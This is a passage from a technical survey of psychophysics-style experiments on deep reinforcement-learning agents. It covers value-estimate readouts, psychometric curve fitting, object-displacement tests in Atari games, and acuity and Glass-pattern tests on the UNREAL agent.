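Value is measured in discounted reward, so it combines a reward's size, its distance and the agent's chance of getting it. With a discount factor of 0.99, a certain reward of 1 is worth $0.99^{20} = 0.82$ when it is 20 steps away and $0.99^{50} = 0.61$ when it is 50 steps away. If an experimenter moves a piece of fruit from 50 steps away to 20, $V$ should rise by 0.21 even though the fruit gives the same reward. A value of 0.82 could also come from an 82% chance of an immediate reward of 1, or from a certain reward of 1.35 that is 50 steps away.

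To compare two objects by the agent's value estimates, the experimenter has to put them at the same distance. The experimenter should measure that distance in agent steps along the route the agent takes, not in pixels. Many Atari agents choose an action only on every fourth frame and repeat it in between, so 20 agent steps last 80 frames.

Training may also remove differences that the experimenter wants to measure. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* trained DQN with every positive reward set to 1 and every negative reward set to −1, so that the same settings would work across games with very different scores. If two targets are equally close and easy to hit, an agent trained this way should give them the same value, even if one earns 10 points and the other 200.

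### Response times and whole rollouts

To measure a response time, the experimenter counts the steps from the change until the agent's action first differs from its action in a run without the change but with the same random draws. The game's frame rate limits the precision. An agent that acts on every fourth frame at 60 frames per second can respond only once every 67 milliseconds.

Excluding trials with no response makes a slow agent look faster, because the slowest trials are the most likely to reach the time limit. The experimenter can instead count each no-response trial as longer than the limit, use the median response time, and report how many such trials there were.

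People often respond slowly when a decision is hard, but a DQN's delays can't be interpreted this way because it does the same amount of computation for every frame. If it responds ten steps after a change, either the picture had to change further before another action became the best one, or something kept the new action from making a difference earlier. An agent with an LSTM can also accumulate information over several steps, so its delays are more like those of people.

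The outcome of a whole rollout, such as which door the agent reaches or whether it survives, is usually what people care about most, but it is also the readout with the most steps between the change and the measurement. Déletang and colleagues estimated outcome probabilities with a flat Dirichlet prior, which treats all probabilities as equally plausible before the first rollout. With two possible outcomes, one that occurs in $m$ of $n$ rollouts gets an estimate of $(m+1)/(n+2)$ instead of $m/n$. If an agent picks the left door in all of 1,000 rollouts, the estimated probability of left is about 0.999, and the right door still has a small nonzero probability.

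### Why a deterministic agent gives a step

Suppose the experimenter displaces the ball by various amounts and records whether the agent moves left. A frozen DQN that always takes its best action responds the same way to the same input every time, so repeating a trial adds no information. For one saved situation, the proportion of left moves is 0 or 1 at each displacement, and the plot is a step rather than an S-shaped curve.

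A smooth curve needs some variation, and the meaning of its slope depends on the source of that variation. One source is the starting situation. If the agent switches from right to left at a displacement of $c_i$ in situation $i$, the average curve at $x$ is the proportion of situations in which $c_i$ is below $x$. Its slope then reflects how much the switching point differs between situations and does not measure uncertainty within the agent. Plotting some of the situations separately is useful because a network may also switch back and forth.

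If the experimenter adds normally distributed jitter with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the ball's position $x$, an agent that switches at $c$ moves left with probability $\Phi((x-c)/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The slope of this curve therefore reflects the $\sigma$ the experimenter chose. An actor-critic agent that samples its actions has a smooth curve even without jitter, $\pi(\text{left} \mid x)$, which the experimenter can read directly from the network without repeated trials.

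Many tests of DQN agents also keep some random exploration, which creates lapses of a known size. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the agent acted at random on 5% of steps during evaluation. With six actions, one in six of those random choices happens to be "left". The curve for the agent's choice on a single step then has the form

$$\psi(x) = \varepsilon g + (1-\varepsilon)\,F(x),$$

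with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $g = 1/6$, and runs from 0.8% to 95.8%. *ALINE* uses this version of the psychometric function, in other notation, for observers who sometimes answer at random. The 4% of errors at the top come from the exploration rule, and an experimenter who overlooked this could mistake them for a failure of the agent's vision.

### Fitting the curve

A common choice for the S-shaped part of the psychometric function is the logistic curve. With guess rate $g$ and lapse rate $\lambda$, this gives

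$$\psi(x) = g + \frac{1-g-\lambda}{1+e^{-\beta(x-\alpha)}}.$$

If the agent gets $m_i$ of $n_i$ trials right at level $x_i$, the log-likelihood of the data is, up to a constant,

$$\ell = \sum_i \big[\, m_i \ln \psi(x_i) + (n_i - m_i)\ln(1-\psi(x_i)) \,\big].$$

A numerical optimiser then looks for the values of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\lambda$ that maximise $\ell$. The experimenter usually fixes $g$ at 0.5 in a two-choice task and restricts $\lambda$ to a plausible range, such as 0 to 0.1. Without that restriction, the optimiser may fit genuinely weak performance with a very high lapse rate.

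Here is another invented example. An agent does a two-choice task with objects 2, 4, 6, 8 and 12 pixels wide, 200 times each, and gets 102, 111, 146, 181 and 192 trials right. These counts match a curve with $\alpha = 6$, $\beta = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.04$ almost exactly. The level at which performance reaches a criterion $c$ is

$$x_c = \alpha + \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{c-g}{1-\lambda-c},$$

so the 75% threshold is 6.17 pixels. Leaving out the lapse rate would cause trouble at 12 pixels, where the same curve with $\lambda = 0$ predicts about one error in 800 trials. The agent made eight in 200. A fit without lapses can only accommodate these errors by flattening the entire curve, which makes the agent look less sensitive to size than it is.

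The standard error of a proportion $p$ measured over $n$ rollouts is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 1,000 rollouts at a single level, it is 1.6 percentage points if the true proportion is 50%, which gives a 95% interval of about ±3 points. If the true proportion is 95%, the standard error is 0.7 points. Dividing the 1,000 rollouts evenly among five levels leaves 200 at each and raises the standard error at the middle of the curve to 3.5 points. To get a 95% interval for the threshold, the experimenter can resample the data many times, refit the curve each time, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the thresholds.

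These figures assume that the rollouts are independent, but rollouts from the same saved situation usually aren't. If $k$ rollouts start from each situation and outcomes from the same situation have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ rollouts contain as much information as $n/(1+(k-1)\rho)$ independent ones. With 100 rollouts from each of ten situations and a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 rollouts are equivalent to about 92 independent ones. Adding situations would increase precision far more than adding rollouts from each. The interval would still apply to only one agent and leave out variation between training runs.

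### Early value readouts

Value estimates were among the first things researchers plotted to understand deep reinforcement-learning agents. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* shows DQN's predicted value over 30 frames of Seaquest. The value jumps when an enemy appears on the left of the screen, peaks when the agent's torpedo is about to hit it, and falls back to roughly its starting level once the enemy is gone.

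This trace fits the definition of value well. The enemy makes a reward available, and the reward becomes closer and more certain as the torpedo approaches. After the hit, the prediction no longer includes the reward because it has already been received. But the trace comes from one stretch of ordinary play, in which the enemy, the torpedo and the submarine all moved. A controlled version would compare a branch with the enemy to one without it.

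The same paper also used value estimates to track learning. Average scores fluctuated widely during training, but the average of the largest $Q$ over a fixed set of situations rose smoothly, so it seemed a steadier sign of progress. Two years later, *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) compared DQN's estimates with the discounted rewards the agent actually got. The estimates were too high in all 49 Atari games tested, and in two games with extreme overestimation, they rose while the scores fell.

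Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, read the actor and the critic separately. They took A3C agents with an LSTM and blurred a small patch of the latest frame, which makes the network less certain about what is there without adding a new object. If $I$ is the original sequence of frames and $I'$ the one with the blurred patch, their two scores for the patch are

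$$S_\pi = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert z(I) - z(I') \rVert^2, \qquad S_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(V(I) - V(I')\big)^2,$$

where $z$ is the list of logits. They repeated this for patches centred on every fifth pixel in each direction, and coloured the frame blue where the actor's score was high and red where the critic's was.

The actor and critic maps were often very different, so measuring only one output would have missed part of the agent's response. In Space Invaders, an alien became important to the actor while the agent was taking aim, then to the critic when the shot was about to earn a reward. In Breakout, the critic's output depended strongly on the far left of the brick wall for about 70 frames after the agent started to dig a tunnel there.

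Both scores are squared, so they show that a patch matters but not whether it makes an action more or less likely. Adding the same number to every logit also raises $S_\pi$, even though it leaves all the probabilities unchanged. With six actions, for example, a shift of 1 gives an $S_\pi$ of 3. Subtracting the average logit before computing the score fixes this. The two scores also can't show whether a patch matters more to the actor or the critic, because logits and values have different units. Atrey and colleagues argue that saliency maps are best used to suggest experiments.

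### Do value estimates show what an agent wants?

An object that raises $V$ is not necessarily one the agent wants. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, ran a large set of relevant experiments on a PPO agent in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional Minecraft in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and avoids starving. The agent gets a reward of 1 the first time in each game that it completes one of 22 achievements, and gains or loses 0.1 as its health changes. Naderi and colleagues froze the agent, edited one or two features of its observation at a time, and checked whether $V$ ranked the versions as the rules of the game imply.

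The player can collect a diamond only with an iron pickaxe, so $V$ should be higher when both are present than when only one or neither is. It was highest with both present in 95.6% of 3,483 situations, compared with 25% for a random ranking. A ripe plant, which the player can eat, had a higher value than an unripe one in 99.3% of 1,883 situations, where chance is 50%. So the critic's output depends on whether a reward is obtainable, not just on whether a valuable object is in view. All of these situations came from a single training run, and they are fairly easy cases because they came from just before the agent collected the item.

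Tools, however, tended to lower $V$. Naderi and colleagues swapped the inventories from early and late in the same game, and the late inventory gave a lower value in both settings for 89% of 10,000 games. This is because $V$ estimates only future reward. The agent is rewarded for a tool when it makes it, so an agent with a full inventory has already received the rewards for most of the achievements. It still makes an iron pickaxe in about 97% of games, so the lower value is not evidence that it dislikes having tools.

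The agent also ended 69% of its games by walking into lava, which kills it without a negative reward. $V$ was negative in 72% of the situations just before this. Naderi and colleagues call situations with negative values "depressed states" and suggest that the agent recognised its health was about to decline. The rewards make an early death attractive when nothing is left to gain, but the negative values don't show that the agent was choosing it for that reason. $V$ averages over everything the policy might do next, and if the policy were certain to step into the lava, the correct value would be 0. A more direct test would be to place lava beside the agent, lower its food and water step by step, and measure whether the probability of stepping in rises. Naderi and colleagues trained a second agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, and it stopped ending its games this way. This change in the agent's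 actions supports their account of the incentive.

A more basic objection for actor-critic agents is that the critic doesn't choose the action. In the network that Greydanus and colleagues used, one output unit gives $V$ and the others give the policy, so deleting the value unit after training wouldn't change how the agent plays. The critic influences the actor during training, but not while an experimenter tests a frozen agent.

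The actor and critic may also rely on different information. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, the features that help predict reward are not always the ones that help choose an action, even when both outputs share most of a network. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) measured this in PPO agents trained on Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. When the actor and critic had separate networks, the critic encoded 35% more information about which training level the agent was in than a shared network did, and the actor encoded 20% less. Changing the scenery so that one level looks like another could therefore change $V$ a lot but hardly affect the agent's behaviour.

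An agent's critic can give the highest value to a different action from the one its policy chooses most often. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), a fixed policy proposed four actions at each step. A program tried each one in a copy of the environment, had the critic evaluate the result, and took the action with the highest value. This raised the success rate to 70%, from 57% when the agent took the most common of the four proposals. The critic's values thus contained useful information that didn't affect the policy's own choices. Its rankings were still far from reliable, with 57% of pairs ordered correctly overall and 71% when the difference between the two values was in the top quarter.

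In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in language models that navigate small grid mazes. They trained a linear readout to predict the value of each move from a model's internal activity. In 34% to 58% of situations, depending on the model, the readout ranked the best move first but the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2% of situations. Unlike a critic, this readout was trained on correct answers that the researchers had computed, so it shows that the information is present in the model but not whether the model uses it as a value. Pushing the internal activity along the readout's direction had limited and inconsistent effects on the model's choices.

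The objection about the critic doesn't apply to a DQN, because its action values determine what it does. But those values can still be systematically too high, because training uses the largest of several noisy estimates, which tends to be an overestimate. If three actions are each worth exactly 1 and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the largest estimate averages 1.08. Each update then passes some of the excess on to earlier situations. The 2015 paper's method, Double DQN, reduces this bias, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) reduces it further by training two sets of action values that correct each other.

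An error that was the same everywhere would cancel out when the experimenter compares two branches. Errors on unfamiliar images don't cancel. Witty and colleagues measured the value estimate error in Amidar,

$$\mathrm{VEE}(s) = \hat{V}(s) - V^\pi(s),$$

where $\hat{V}$ is the network's estimate and $V^\pi$ is the return the agent really gets from $s$ under its own policy. In ordinary games the errors were small and fell about equally on both sides of zero. In unfamiliar situations the network always overestimated, and it did so most where the agent played worst. After some of the changes, the agent often stood still until an enemy caught it, while its estimates remained high. *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) makes the same point about familiar objects in new combinations. If the training environment never produces a combination,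 more exploration there cannot fix the network's estimate of its value. Single-factor experiments create such combinations all the time.

Value estimates are still useful, but they need to be recorded with the action and checked against actual returns. The experimenter can let the agent play on from each branch many times and average the discounted rewards, using the same discount factor and reward clipping as in training. If these returns have a standard deviation of 0.5, 1,000 independent rollouts per branch give the difference in mean return between two branches a standard error of 0.022. That is barely precise enough to confirm a change of 0.05 like the one in the paddle example, though sharing seeds between the branches helps.

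To check the value of an action the agent didn't choose, the experimenter forces that action for one step and then returns control to the policy. Suppose that moving the opponent's paddle in Pong lowers $V$ but doesn't change the agent's first actions. If the agent then loses more points, the critic has correctly predicted that a better-placed opponent will return more shots. If it doesn't, the critic has responded to an unfamiliar picture. Neither result is evidence that the agent uses the opponent's paddle to choose its actions, because that would have to show up in how it moves its own paddle.

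## What happens when objects are moved?

Experimenters can also study what determines how a Pong agent moves its paddle by recording ordinary games and looking for a formula that reproduces its moves. Penkov and Ramamoorthy (2017) did this for a DQN in *Explaining Transition Systems through Program Induction*. They recorded a single game, extracted the positions of the ball and both paddles from each frame, and used a search program to build short formulas by adding, subtracting and scaling these positions. The search favoured simple formulas that closely matched the agent's recorded moves.

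One of the best formulas was, in simplified notation,

$$a = k\,(b - p),$$

where $b$ is the height of the ball, $p$ is the height of the agent's paddle and $a$ is the paddle's movement. Engineers call this a proportional controller, because the push toward the ball grows with the distance from it. The top-ranked formula gave $p$ a slightly larger coefficient than $b$. Penkov and Ramamoorthy interpret this as damping, but damping normally depends on velocity, which the formula doesn't contain. The unequal coefficients instead make the paddle settle slightly off the ball's height. If the coefficient of $p$ were 5% larger, for example, a ball at height 100 would bring the paddle to about 95.

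Over 100 games, an agent that followed this formula won by an average of 11.1 points, compared with 18.9 for the DQN. Following the ball is therefore enough to win at Pong, but this doesn't show that the DQN follows the ball. The opponent's paddle is usually at almost the same height as the ball, so a formula with the opponent's height in place of $b$ might have fitted the recorded game about as well.

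Moving one object at a time would separate the two. Suppose the agent steers toward the height

$$t = w\,b + (1 - w)\,q,$$

where $q$ is the height of the opponent's paddle. As long as $b$ and $q$ are nearly equal, every value of $w$ predicts nearly the same moves. If the experimenter holds the opponent's paddle 30 pixels below its normal place and the agent's paddle ends up 6 pixels lower than it otherwise would, $1 - w$ is 0.2 and $w$ is 0.8. Moving only the ball by 30 pixels should then shift the agent's paddle by 24. If it doesn't, the formula itself is wrong, which no amount of fitting to ordinary games would have revealed.

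The motionless-opponent test by Blüml and colleagues comes close to this. An agent that followed only the ball should do at least as well there as in the normal game, yet their DQN lost heavily. Their network was different from the one in the 2017 study, and the two may have learned different strategies. Still, the result shows that a good fit to ordinary play is weak evidence of what happens once an object is somewhere else.

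### Launch angles and tunnels in Breakout

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. When Tosch and colleagues launched the ball at 72 angles, 5° apart, their PPO agent coped with most of them, including angles at which no game had started during training. Its scores varied a lot from trial to trial. No agent could score from a horizontal launch, but among the other angles, the PPO agent had the most difficulty with vertical launches. It sometimes kept its paddle exactly under the ball and repeatedly sent it straight back up. A ball on a vertical path can hit only the bricks directly above it, so the score stopped rising even though the agent kept returning the ball.

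This is good evidence that the agent can return balls from many directions, but using the score makes the test easier than it looks, because the launch angle affects only the ball's first flight. After the agent hits the ball, the rest of the game consists of bounces like those in its training. A stricter test would measure whether the agent returns the first ball.

The second Breakout experiment tested a more ambitious claim, suggested by researchers since 2015, that agents learn to dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball gets behind it and clears many bricks from above. For each brick in the wall, Tosch and colleagues removed all the others in its column, leaving an almost finished tunnel, and measured how long the agent took to hit the remaining brick. The median time ranged from 17 to 400 steps, depending on the brick.

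If the agent aimed for tunnels, that last brick would be an excellent target wherever it was. Some columns might be harder to reach than others, but the wall is symmetric, so Tosch and colleagues expected matching columns on the left and right to take about equally long. They didn't. The agent cleared one column near the centre very quickly, and the column to its left and some bricks in the upper left a bit more slowly. All the other bricks took longer, and about the same time as each other. When the researchers watched the games, they saw the agent send the ball to the same places whatever the wall looked like.

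This habit is enough to explain the tunnels. An agent that keeps hitting the same part of the wall will eventually make a tunnel there, even if it never responds to the state of the wall. The saliency results for Breakout also fit this explanation, because the critic's output can depend on a half-dug tunnel, which predicts reward, even if the actor doesn't steer the ball toward it.

The experiment doesn't rule out tunnelling in general. It tested one PPO agent, whereas the best-known claims concerned DQN and A3C. An agent might also respond to the gap but aim too poorly to hit it. It would help to compare how long the agent takes to hit the same brick when the rest of its column is empty and when it is full, because using the same brick controls for how easy each column is to reach. An agent that aims for tunnels should be somewhat faster when the column is empty, even if its aim is poor.

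### Enemies and shields

To test whether an agent avoids enemies in the maze game Amidar, Tosch and colleagues started all the enemies close to the player. They repeated the test with each of the four enemy movement rules: the lookup table from training, diagonal bouncing, random turns, and pursuit on sight. To their surprise, the agent did well. It used its jumps, which let the player get past enemies, right at the start of the game.

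Tosch and colleagues then disabled jumping. This made little difference when the enemies started in their normal places, but when they started close to the player, the player died quickly under every rule except the lookup table, which undoes the change at once. Tosch and colleagues conclude that the agent may have memorised the enemies' usual paths instead of learning to avoid enemies.

That is plausible, but a player surrounded by five enemies may be unable to escape without jumping. Testing human players, or agents trained with nearby enemies, could show how much of the loss was avoidable. It is also unclear why the agent jumped. If it is just as likely to jump at the start of a normal game, when the enemies are far away, then jumping was a habit that happened to help. If it becomes more likely to jump only when an enemy is near, it has learned something about enemies.

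Witty and colleagues moved objects less drastically in the same game, and their agent still had trouble. Starting the player on a random free tile was among the most damaging changes. They also found that performance was worst where the activity in the network's last layer differed most from its activity during training.

The standard agent may struggle with altered games because its training was too narrow. Amidar is deterministic and always starts from the same position, so an agent in training sees a narrow range of arrangements. Witty and colleagues trained another agent with 50 random actions at the start of every game, and it earned almost twice as much as the standard agent under every change they made to the game's state. When an enemy was shifted, it did nearly as well as an agent trained with shifted enemies from the beginning. More training without this variety slightly reduced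 performance in the altered games.

In Space Invaders, the player can shelter from alien fire under three shields, and Tosch and colleagues tested whether an agent does so. They ran games with all three shields, with none, and with only the first, second or third, and counted how many steps the agent spent at each horizontal position. An agent that sought shelter should have moved toward the one remaining shield, but this agent kept to the same positions in every condition.

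The position count is a better measure here than the score, because an agent could change where it stands without gaining or losing points. However, Tosch and colleagues note that even random actions score fairly well in their version of Space Invaders, so the agent had little reason to learn to hide. Its indifference to the shields may be due more to the game than to the training method.

### A reward in another part of the room

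The clearest of the early experiments used a much simpler environment. Déletang and colleagues trained two agents to collect a reward in a square room. Both started from random positions, but the reward could be anywhere for one agent and was always in the southern quadrant for the other. In an ordinary test with rewards in the south, the two performed similarly, with success rates of 98.8% and 96.5%.

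The experimenters then set up 1,000 such situations per agent, moved the reward to an arbitrary place before the agent acted, and recorded whether the agent collected it.

| Location of the reward | Trained on the whole room | Trained on the south only |
|---|---|---|
| South | 0.988 | 0.986 |
| West | 0.988 | 0.711 |
| East | 0.987 | 0.507 |
| North | 0.985 | 0.230 |

The agent trained on the whole room is a control. Because it succeeds everywhere, the south-trained agent's failures in the north must come from its training, not simply from rewards there being harder to reach. A single average would have hidden most of this. If the reward were equally likely to be in each quadrant, the south-trained agent would succeed 61% of the time, as could an agent that is mediocre everywhere.

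Déletang and colleagues point out that success falls with distance from the south, so the agent did generalise to some extent. Distance explains why the north is worst, but not why the west is so much better than the east. If the trials were spread evenly, each quadrant had about 250, and the gap of 20 percentage points is nearly five times its standard error. The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in the test. It could be a quirk of this training run, and training a few more agents in the same way would show whether it is.

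The readout also doesn't show how the agent fails. It might head south out of habit and never find the reward, or it might set off toward the reward and get stuck. Recording its first few moves would distinguish these two failures. Déletang and colleagues suggest dividing the room into smaller areas. With enough areas, the experiment would give a curve of success against distance, much like a psychometric function.

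In these results, the agents cope better with changes to things that varied in training. The ball in Breakout moves all over the screen in training, and the agent copes when its launch angle changes. The agents do badly where training lacked this variety, as with the south-trained agent, which never saw a reward in the north, and Amidar, which always starts from the same position. In Pong, the combination of positions matters, because the opponent's paddle visits many heights in training but is almost never far from the height of the ball.

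### Newer agents and smaller shifts

Blüml and colleagues tested several position changes in their 2025 study of altered Atari games and found much the same fragility in most agents, but not all. The table gives scores for four of their agents before and after each change. Each score is the mean of the middle half of the results. IMPALA is an actor-critic agent from 2018 with a more complex network than the others, and i-DQN is a 2025 relative of DQN that learns a sequence of action-value functions.

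| Change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | i-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders: shields 1 pixel to the right | 4,173 → 1,314 | 1,406 → 1,533 | 11,514 → 10,415 | 3,225 → 3,853 |
| Space Invaders: shields 3 pixels to the right | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 3,225 → 1,037 |
| Boxing: boxers' positions swapped | 92 → 47 | 99 → 57 | 94 → 94 | 96 → 67 |
| Fishing Derby: fish kept to the two sides | 32 → −90 | 41 → −98 | 34 → 27 | 32 → 20 |
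| Bowling: player shifted | 34 → 36 | 67 → 63 | 45 → 39 | 42 → 43 |
| Pong: opponent still while ball approaches | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | 19 → −18 |
| Frostbite: ice floes aligned and stopped | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 6,198 → 0 |

The shield test is the closest thing here to a psychophysical measurement because it uses three displacements (0, 1 and 3 pixels). DQN loses 69% of its score at one pixel and 89% at three. i-DQN shows no loss at one pixel but loses 68% at three. The drops for PPO and IMPALA are small enough that the confidence intervals overlap. With more displacements, an experimenter could estimate how far the shields must move for each agent to lose half its score.

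After the standard preprocessing, the three-pixel shift moves the shields by only about 1.6 pixels in the image that the network receives. Blüml and colleagues say that people often don't notice the change. It also seems unlikely to make the game much harder, so the 89% loss suggests that the policy depends on the exact picture. This need not contradict the Toybox result, because an agent that never uses the shields for shelter may still choose worse actions when the familiar pattern of pixels changes.

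The structure of the standard Atari network helps explain why position can matter so much. Delfosse and colleagues describe it in *JAXtari* as three convolutional layers followed by a fully connected layer of 512 units. The convolutional layers turn an 84 × 84 pixel image into a 7 × 7 grid of cells with 64 features each. They apply the same filters everywhere, but the fully connected layer has separate weights for each cell. Neighbouring cells are 8 pixels apart in the input, so if an object moves by 8 pixels, the same features appear one cell over, where the fully connected layer applies different weights to them. A smaller shift changes the features because the filters skip some positions as they move across the image. The network can learn to treat an object alike in different places, but only if the object's position varies during training, and the shields in Space Invaders always start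 in the same spot.

One result from Amidar fits this account. Witty and colleagues tried several smaller networks, and halving the fully connected layers improved performance in altered games more than removing a convolutional layer or halving the number of filters. However, a smaller layer could also help for other reasons, such as by reducing memorisation of any kind.

Moving objects doesn't always lower an agent's score. The Bowling scores barely changed, perhaps because bowlers in this game can move before they throw, so the agents had already seen them in different places. These agents also had little skill to lose, since they scored far below the 300 points of a perfect game. The Frostbite result is hard to attribute to position, because the experimenters both lined up the floes and stopped them from moving.

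IMPALA is the main exception to the early pattern. It kept its full score in Boxing and most of it in Fishing Derby, where DQN and PPO lost almost as badly as the game allows. This shows that an agent can play the altered version of Fishing Derby well without further training. In Pong, IMPALA still won, by 6 points instead of 9, which suggests that it relies much less on the opponent's paddle than the other agents do. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its training method, including the way it collects experience from many games at once, may be responsible. But IMPALA differs from the others in both its network and its training, so this comparison can't show which made it more robust. It also wasn't robust in every game, since its score collapsed in Frostbite.

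Giving agents a description of the objects instead of the raw screen does not reliably solve the problem either. Blüml and colleagues tested six PPO agents that received masks or lists of objects. All six won at ordinary Boxing, but three lost after the boxers swapped positions. An agent that receives exact coordinates can still learn a policy that works only for the coordinates it usually gets.

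The most recent large test, from October 2026, points the same way but says less about position. Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on 15 JAXtari games, three runs per game, and tested them on a wide range of changes without further training. They measured how the agent's advantage over random play changed. If $A$ is the agent's score minus the score of random play in the original game, and $A'$ is the same difference in the modified game, the performance change is

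$$PC = \frac{A' - A}{|A|}.$$

$PC$ subtracts the random score because a change can make points easier to get by accident. If an agent's score falls from 100 to 60 while random play rises from 10 to 30, the raw loss is 40%, but $PC$ is −0.67. A value of 0 means no change, and −1 means the agent has dropped to the level of random play.

$PC$ was negative for most of the changes, including many that should have made the games easier. However, the overall figures combine moved objects with new colours, speeds and rules. The agents were newly trained, but their methods were older: PPO dates from 2017 and the network design from 2015. The main advance is that experiments now take less time. Training a PPO agent from pixels for 100 million steps took 32 minutes on average in JAXtari, so ten training runs for a proper curve of score against displacement would take between five and six hours on one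 graphics processor.

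## How small, faint or noisy can an object be before the agent misses it?

If an agent doesn't respond when an experimenter moves an object, it may have learned to ignore the object, or the object may be too small or faint for its network to detect. Standard preprocessing can leave an Atari object only a pixel or two across. To find the limit, the experimenter shrinks the object, fades it or adds noise until the agent's answers are no better than chance. Leibo and colleagues used all three methods on the UNREAL agent in 2018, and few later studies of game-playing agents have measured thresholds as directly.

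### Acuity and contrast

The Landolt C, a standard eyesight test, is a ring with a single gap. The observer says which way the gap faces as the rings shrink, until the answers become unreliable. Leibo and colleagues trained UNREAL to take this test on Psychlab's virtual monitor, with a staircase that adjusted the ring's size and contrast. Their one human observer, who was also an author, sat about 30 cm from a 24-inch monitor and took the same test at 640 × 640 pixels and at UNREAL's resolution, 84 × 84. DeepMind reports that human results on all eight Psychlab tasks match standard findings in psychology, which suggests that the virtual monitor doesn't distort the tests much.

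UNREAL's accuracy rose with ring size along an S-shaped curve like the human one, but it needed larger rings. The human had more pixels at 640 × 640, but UNREAL was also worse when both had 84 × 84, so resolution alone doesn't determine acuity. Since the human could find the gap in the 84 × 84 images, they must contain enough information to locate it, and UNREAL fails to use that information. One human observer is enough to show this, and the smaller game window at 84 × 84 doesn't weaken the argument because it should have made the test harder for the human.

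Showing how far UNREAL falls short of people in general would take a larger sample than one observer. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, for example, kept the data of 97 people and ran each of its three agents through the full set of tasks 50 times.

UNREAL was less accurate than the human at moderate contrasts but more accurate at the lowest ones. Their accuracy curves therefore cross, and UNREAL has the lower threshold only if the accuracy criterion is set below the crossing point. UNREAL may do better with faint rings because it receives brightness as numbers and can learn to use even a tiny difference, whereas a person has to see that difference on a monitor. This wouldn't explain why UNREAL does worse at moderate contrasts.

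Averaging accuracy over all directions of the gap can also mislead. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (Wasif, Sandhu and Hu, 2026) tested four general chat models on charts of the letter E turned in four directions. In the models' default mode, accuracy ranged from 43% to 97%, where guessing would give 25%. Errors depended heavily on direction. Claude got every letter right on a chart where they all pointed down, and every letter wrong where they all pointed up. The letters shrank from row to row, but the paper reports accuracy by direction and not by size, so its results don't give an acuity threshold.

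### How detail can disappear inside the network

Leibo and colleagues suggest that UNREAL may lose the gap between the layers of its network. As the convolutional layers shrink the image, fine detail can vanish or turn into a misleading coarser pattern, which engineers call aliasing. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) illustrates this with a row of eight pixels:

$$0,\ 0,\ 1,\ 1,\ 0,\ 0,\ 1,\ 1$$

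If a layer keeps the larger number from each pair in the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, the result is 0, 1, 0, 1, and the gaps remain. If the pattern moves one pixel to the left, the row becomes 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, and the same layer outputs 1, 1, 1, 1, with no gaps. Filters that skip positions have the same problem.

On this account, UNREAL's accuracy with a small ring should depend on exactly where the gap falls. Leibo and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but an experimenter could by moving the ring one pixel at a time. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) found that a one-pixel shift can drastically change an image classifier's output. Blurring the image before each reduction in resolution helps only partly. In one of the paper's tests with blurring, a one-pixel shift still changed the prediction about 15% of the time.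 Blurring also removes some of the fine detail that an acuity test requires. A better test of the explanation would be to train a network that keeps the full resolution through its first few layers and see whether its acuity improves.

### Finding a pattern in noise

A Glass pattern tests whether an observer can combine small details into a large shape. It consists of randomly placed dots, each with a partner at a set distance. In a concentric pattern, every pair lies along an imaginary circle around the centre, so people see rings. *MEG Responses to the Perception of Global Structure within Glass Patterns* defines coherence as the proportion of pairs that fit the pattern.

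In each Psychlab trial, the observer chose between a concentric pattern and a random one with the same average distance between dots. Leibo and colleagues lowered the coherence by adding noise dots, which also made the pattern denser. The MEG study kept the density constant by turning some of the dot pairs to random angles. With all-white or all-black dots on a grey background, UNREAL and the human both reached 75% correct at a coherence of about 0.5. UNREAL probably didn't succeed by memorising patterns, because a program can generate endless new ones.

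Other human thresholds may be based on a different criterion and guess rate. In *Deficits in Face Recognition and Consequent Quality-of-Life Factors*, for example, participants chose among four patterns, and the threshold was the coherence at which they chose correctly 62.5% of the time.

UNREAL matched the human here despite its weaker acuity, which is surprising because an observer has to detect the pairs before combining them. Leibo and colleagues suggest that UNREAL misreads many individual pairs but compensates by using the whole pattern. Even if each of 100 pairs independently pointed to the right answer only 60% of the time, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time.

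However, this doesn't explain why the thresholds are equal, because an observer that misreads more pairs should need a higher coherence to reach 75%. Perhaps the dots were large enough that acuity didn't matter, or the human was less efficient at combining the pairs. Enlarging the whole pattern would help decide between these explanations, because it should lower UNREAL's threshold only if poor acuity was raising it.

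Neither UNREAL nor the human could reliably detect a pattern in which each pair had one white and one black dot. Psychologists already knew this about people, but Leibo and colleagues think theirs is probably the first such result in an artificial system not designed to show it. A filter that adds up brightness along a line would have this difficulty, because a white dot and a black dot on a grey background cancel each other out.

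The shared failure is still only weak evidence that UNREAL and people process these patterns in the same way, because an agent can also fail for lack of suitable training. UNREAL also failed at random-dot motion, but in *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*, Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026) trained other agents to do a version of that task. Like UNREAL, these agents combine convolutional layers with an LSTM, and a logistic curve fitted their accuracy almost perfectly.

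### UNREAL learned large targets faster

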